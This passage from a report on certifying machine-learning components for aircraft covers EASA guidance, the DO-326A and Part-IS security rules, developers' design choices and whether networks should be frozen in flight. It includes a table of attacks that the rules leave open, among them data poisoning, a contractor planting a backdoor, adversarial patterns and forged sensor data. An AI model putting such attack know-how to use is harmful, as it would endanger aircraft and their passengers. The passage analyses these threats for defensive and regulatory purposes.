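EASA's wording makes this argument harder to use, because Issue 02 allows no reduction in assurance level for items inside the learned part of a system. Bezzecchi and colleagues read this to mean that a network's assurance level can't be lowered merely because the network is one part of a larger system. A designer could reply that the guard sits outside the learned part and changes what a failure of the network can do. That seems a fair reading of the text, but it would have to hold up in a real application.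 Without this argument, fixed networks would have little prospect of flying a passenger aircraft under the present limits, and learning networks would have none.

### Security rules and training data

Europe and the United States share a security standard for aircraft designs, which Americans call DO-326A and Europeans call ED-202A. It sets out how a manufacturer should assess the danger from "intentional unauthorized electronic interaction", which includes malware and forged data but not physical attacks or jamming. Part-IS, a set of European regulations that began to apply in 2025 and 2026, covers organisations rather than aircraft designs. Companies must identify and manage information-security risks that could affect flight safety, including those from contractors, and report incidents.

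Neither sets specific criteria for learned components. The table therefore gives an interpretation of how they apply to attacks discussed earlier.

| Attack | What the rules cover | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder alters training images on the developer's server | Part-IS requires the company to manage this risk | How to show that a large set of images is still sound |
| A contractor plants a backdoor while labelling images | Part-IS covers risks from contractors | How to find a backdoor in a network that passes its tests |
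| Someone replaces the parameter file on the aircraft | DO-326A covers unauthorised changes | Little, if the file is meant to stay the same |
| Someone places a crafted pattern in the camera's view | DO-326A probably does not apply, since the attack is physical | How large a disturbance the network must withstand |
| False sensor data mislead a component that learns in flight | DO-326A covers forged data | When the aircraft should stop learning, and which updates it should discard |

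The backdoor row is the most worrying for a fixed network. The contractor has permission to handle the images, so access controls do not prevent the backdoor, and neither does signing the finished network. For a component that learns in flight, the last row is worse because the harmful change arrives through the same route as every useful change.

Work on these gaps has begun. In Issue 02, EASA holds that the existing principles of security assessment still apply but need extra guidance for AI, and it devotes a section to the subject. EASA also includes the Part-IS regulation in the terms of reference for its AI rules. The AI Act goes further than the older aviation standards by naming data poisoning and adversarial examples among the attacks that developers should address. But SAE International and EUROCAE excluded information security from the first issue of their standard and approved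 a separate group on it only in July 2025. The report on security concerns is also a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

A manufacturer could therefore comply fully with the first issue of the main machine-learning standard without considering deliberate attacks. It would have to do the security work under other rules, which do not specify how to test a network for poisoning.

### What developers have chosen

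Developers' public statements mostly match these limits. Kairós Aeroespacial, whose cockpit software EASA selected as a finalist in a 2026 competition, keeps AI away from the controls. The software organises information and compares options for the crew, and Ryan quotes the company as saying "the pilot remains the decision-maker". EASA reports that aviation's safety standards have led some other applicants to return to knowledge-based methods, which reason from facts and rules written by people.

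Collins Aerospace uses a fixed network but has started by having it give only advice that a pilot can ignore. Cofer, who works there and co-wrote the certification paper, also led much of the work on guards for the taxiing and collision-avoidance networks. So the company has tested learned components in more demanding roles than the one it took to the FAA.

Shield AI and the US Air Force give AI more authority, with the guards described earlier in place. The Air Force can authorise its own test flights of the X-62A without a civil type certificate. An aircraft can be under AI control without learning in flight, because engineers can retrain the policy between flights and keep the network fixed while the aircraft is in the air.

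These choices are only moderate evidence about safety, because a company that wants to sell aircraft will choose a design it can get certified, even if another would be safer. Bezzecchi and colleagues list functions they hope AI will bring to helicopters, such as finding casualties, detecting obstacles and predicting mechanical faults. Fixed networks could perform all of these functions, which suggests that the ban on in-flight learning is not yet limiting manufacturers much.

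### Whether fixing the network is the right rule

The strongest practical reason to freeze a network before flight is that everyone then knows which version is flying. Engineers can test and sign that version, every aircraft in the fleet carries it, and investigators can run it again after an accident. If a fault appears, the manufacturer can correct it once for the whole fleet. In-flight learning makes each of these tasks harder.

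The original case for learning in flight, that an aircraft may suffer damage nobody foresaw, is also the argument against allowing only frozen models. Learning assurance requires engineers to define the operating conditions in advance, and they cannot include damage they did not foresee. The restriction therefore rules out a possible remedy when the aircraft most needs one.

Invented numbers can show how the two arguments compare. Suppose unforeseen damage occurs once in 10 million flight hours, and learning raises the chance of survival from 20% to 60%. Learning then prevents one accident in every 25 million hours. If it is active on every flight, it must cause less than one accident in every 25 million hours to be worthwhile. Showing this by flight experience alone would take 75 million hours without an accident caused by learning. A fleet of 1,000 air taxis, each flying 2,000 hours a year,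 would need more than 37 years to fly that many hours.

The comparison changes if the learning function stays locked until the aircraft detects damage. Suppose the detector unlocks it by mistake once in 100,000 hours, and one such mistake in 1,000 leads to an accident. Learning would then cause one accident in 100 million hours, a quarter as many as it prevents. The evidence is also much easier to collect. About 3,000 deliberate activations on healthy aircraft without an accident would support the figure of one in 1,000, and operators could count false alarms for years with the learning function disconnected.

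An attacker could still try to trigger the detector, so the aircraft would need a guard and firm limits on what the learning can change. Engineers would also have to show that learning improves survival, which flight tests have not yet done for severe damage. For now, keeping the network fixed in flight is the sensible rule for aircraft with passengers. The weakness of the current documents is that they give developers no agreed way to qualify for an exception. Cargo drones over empty land would be a reasonable place to try one, since the FAA already favours them for early experience with AI.
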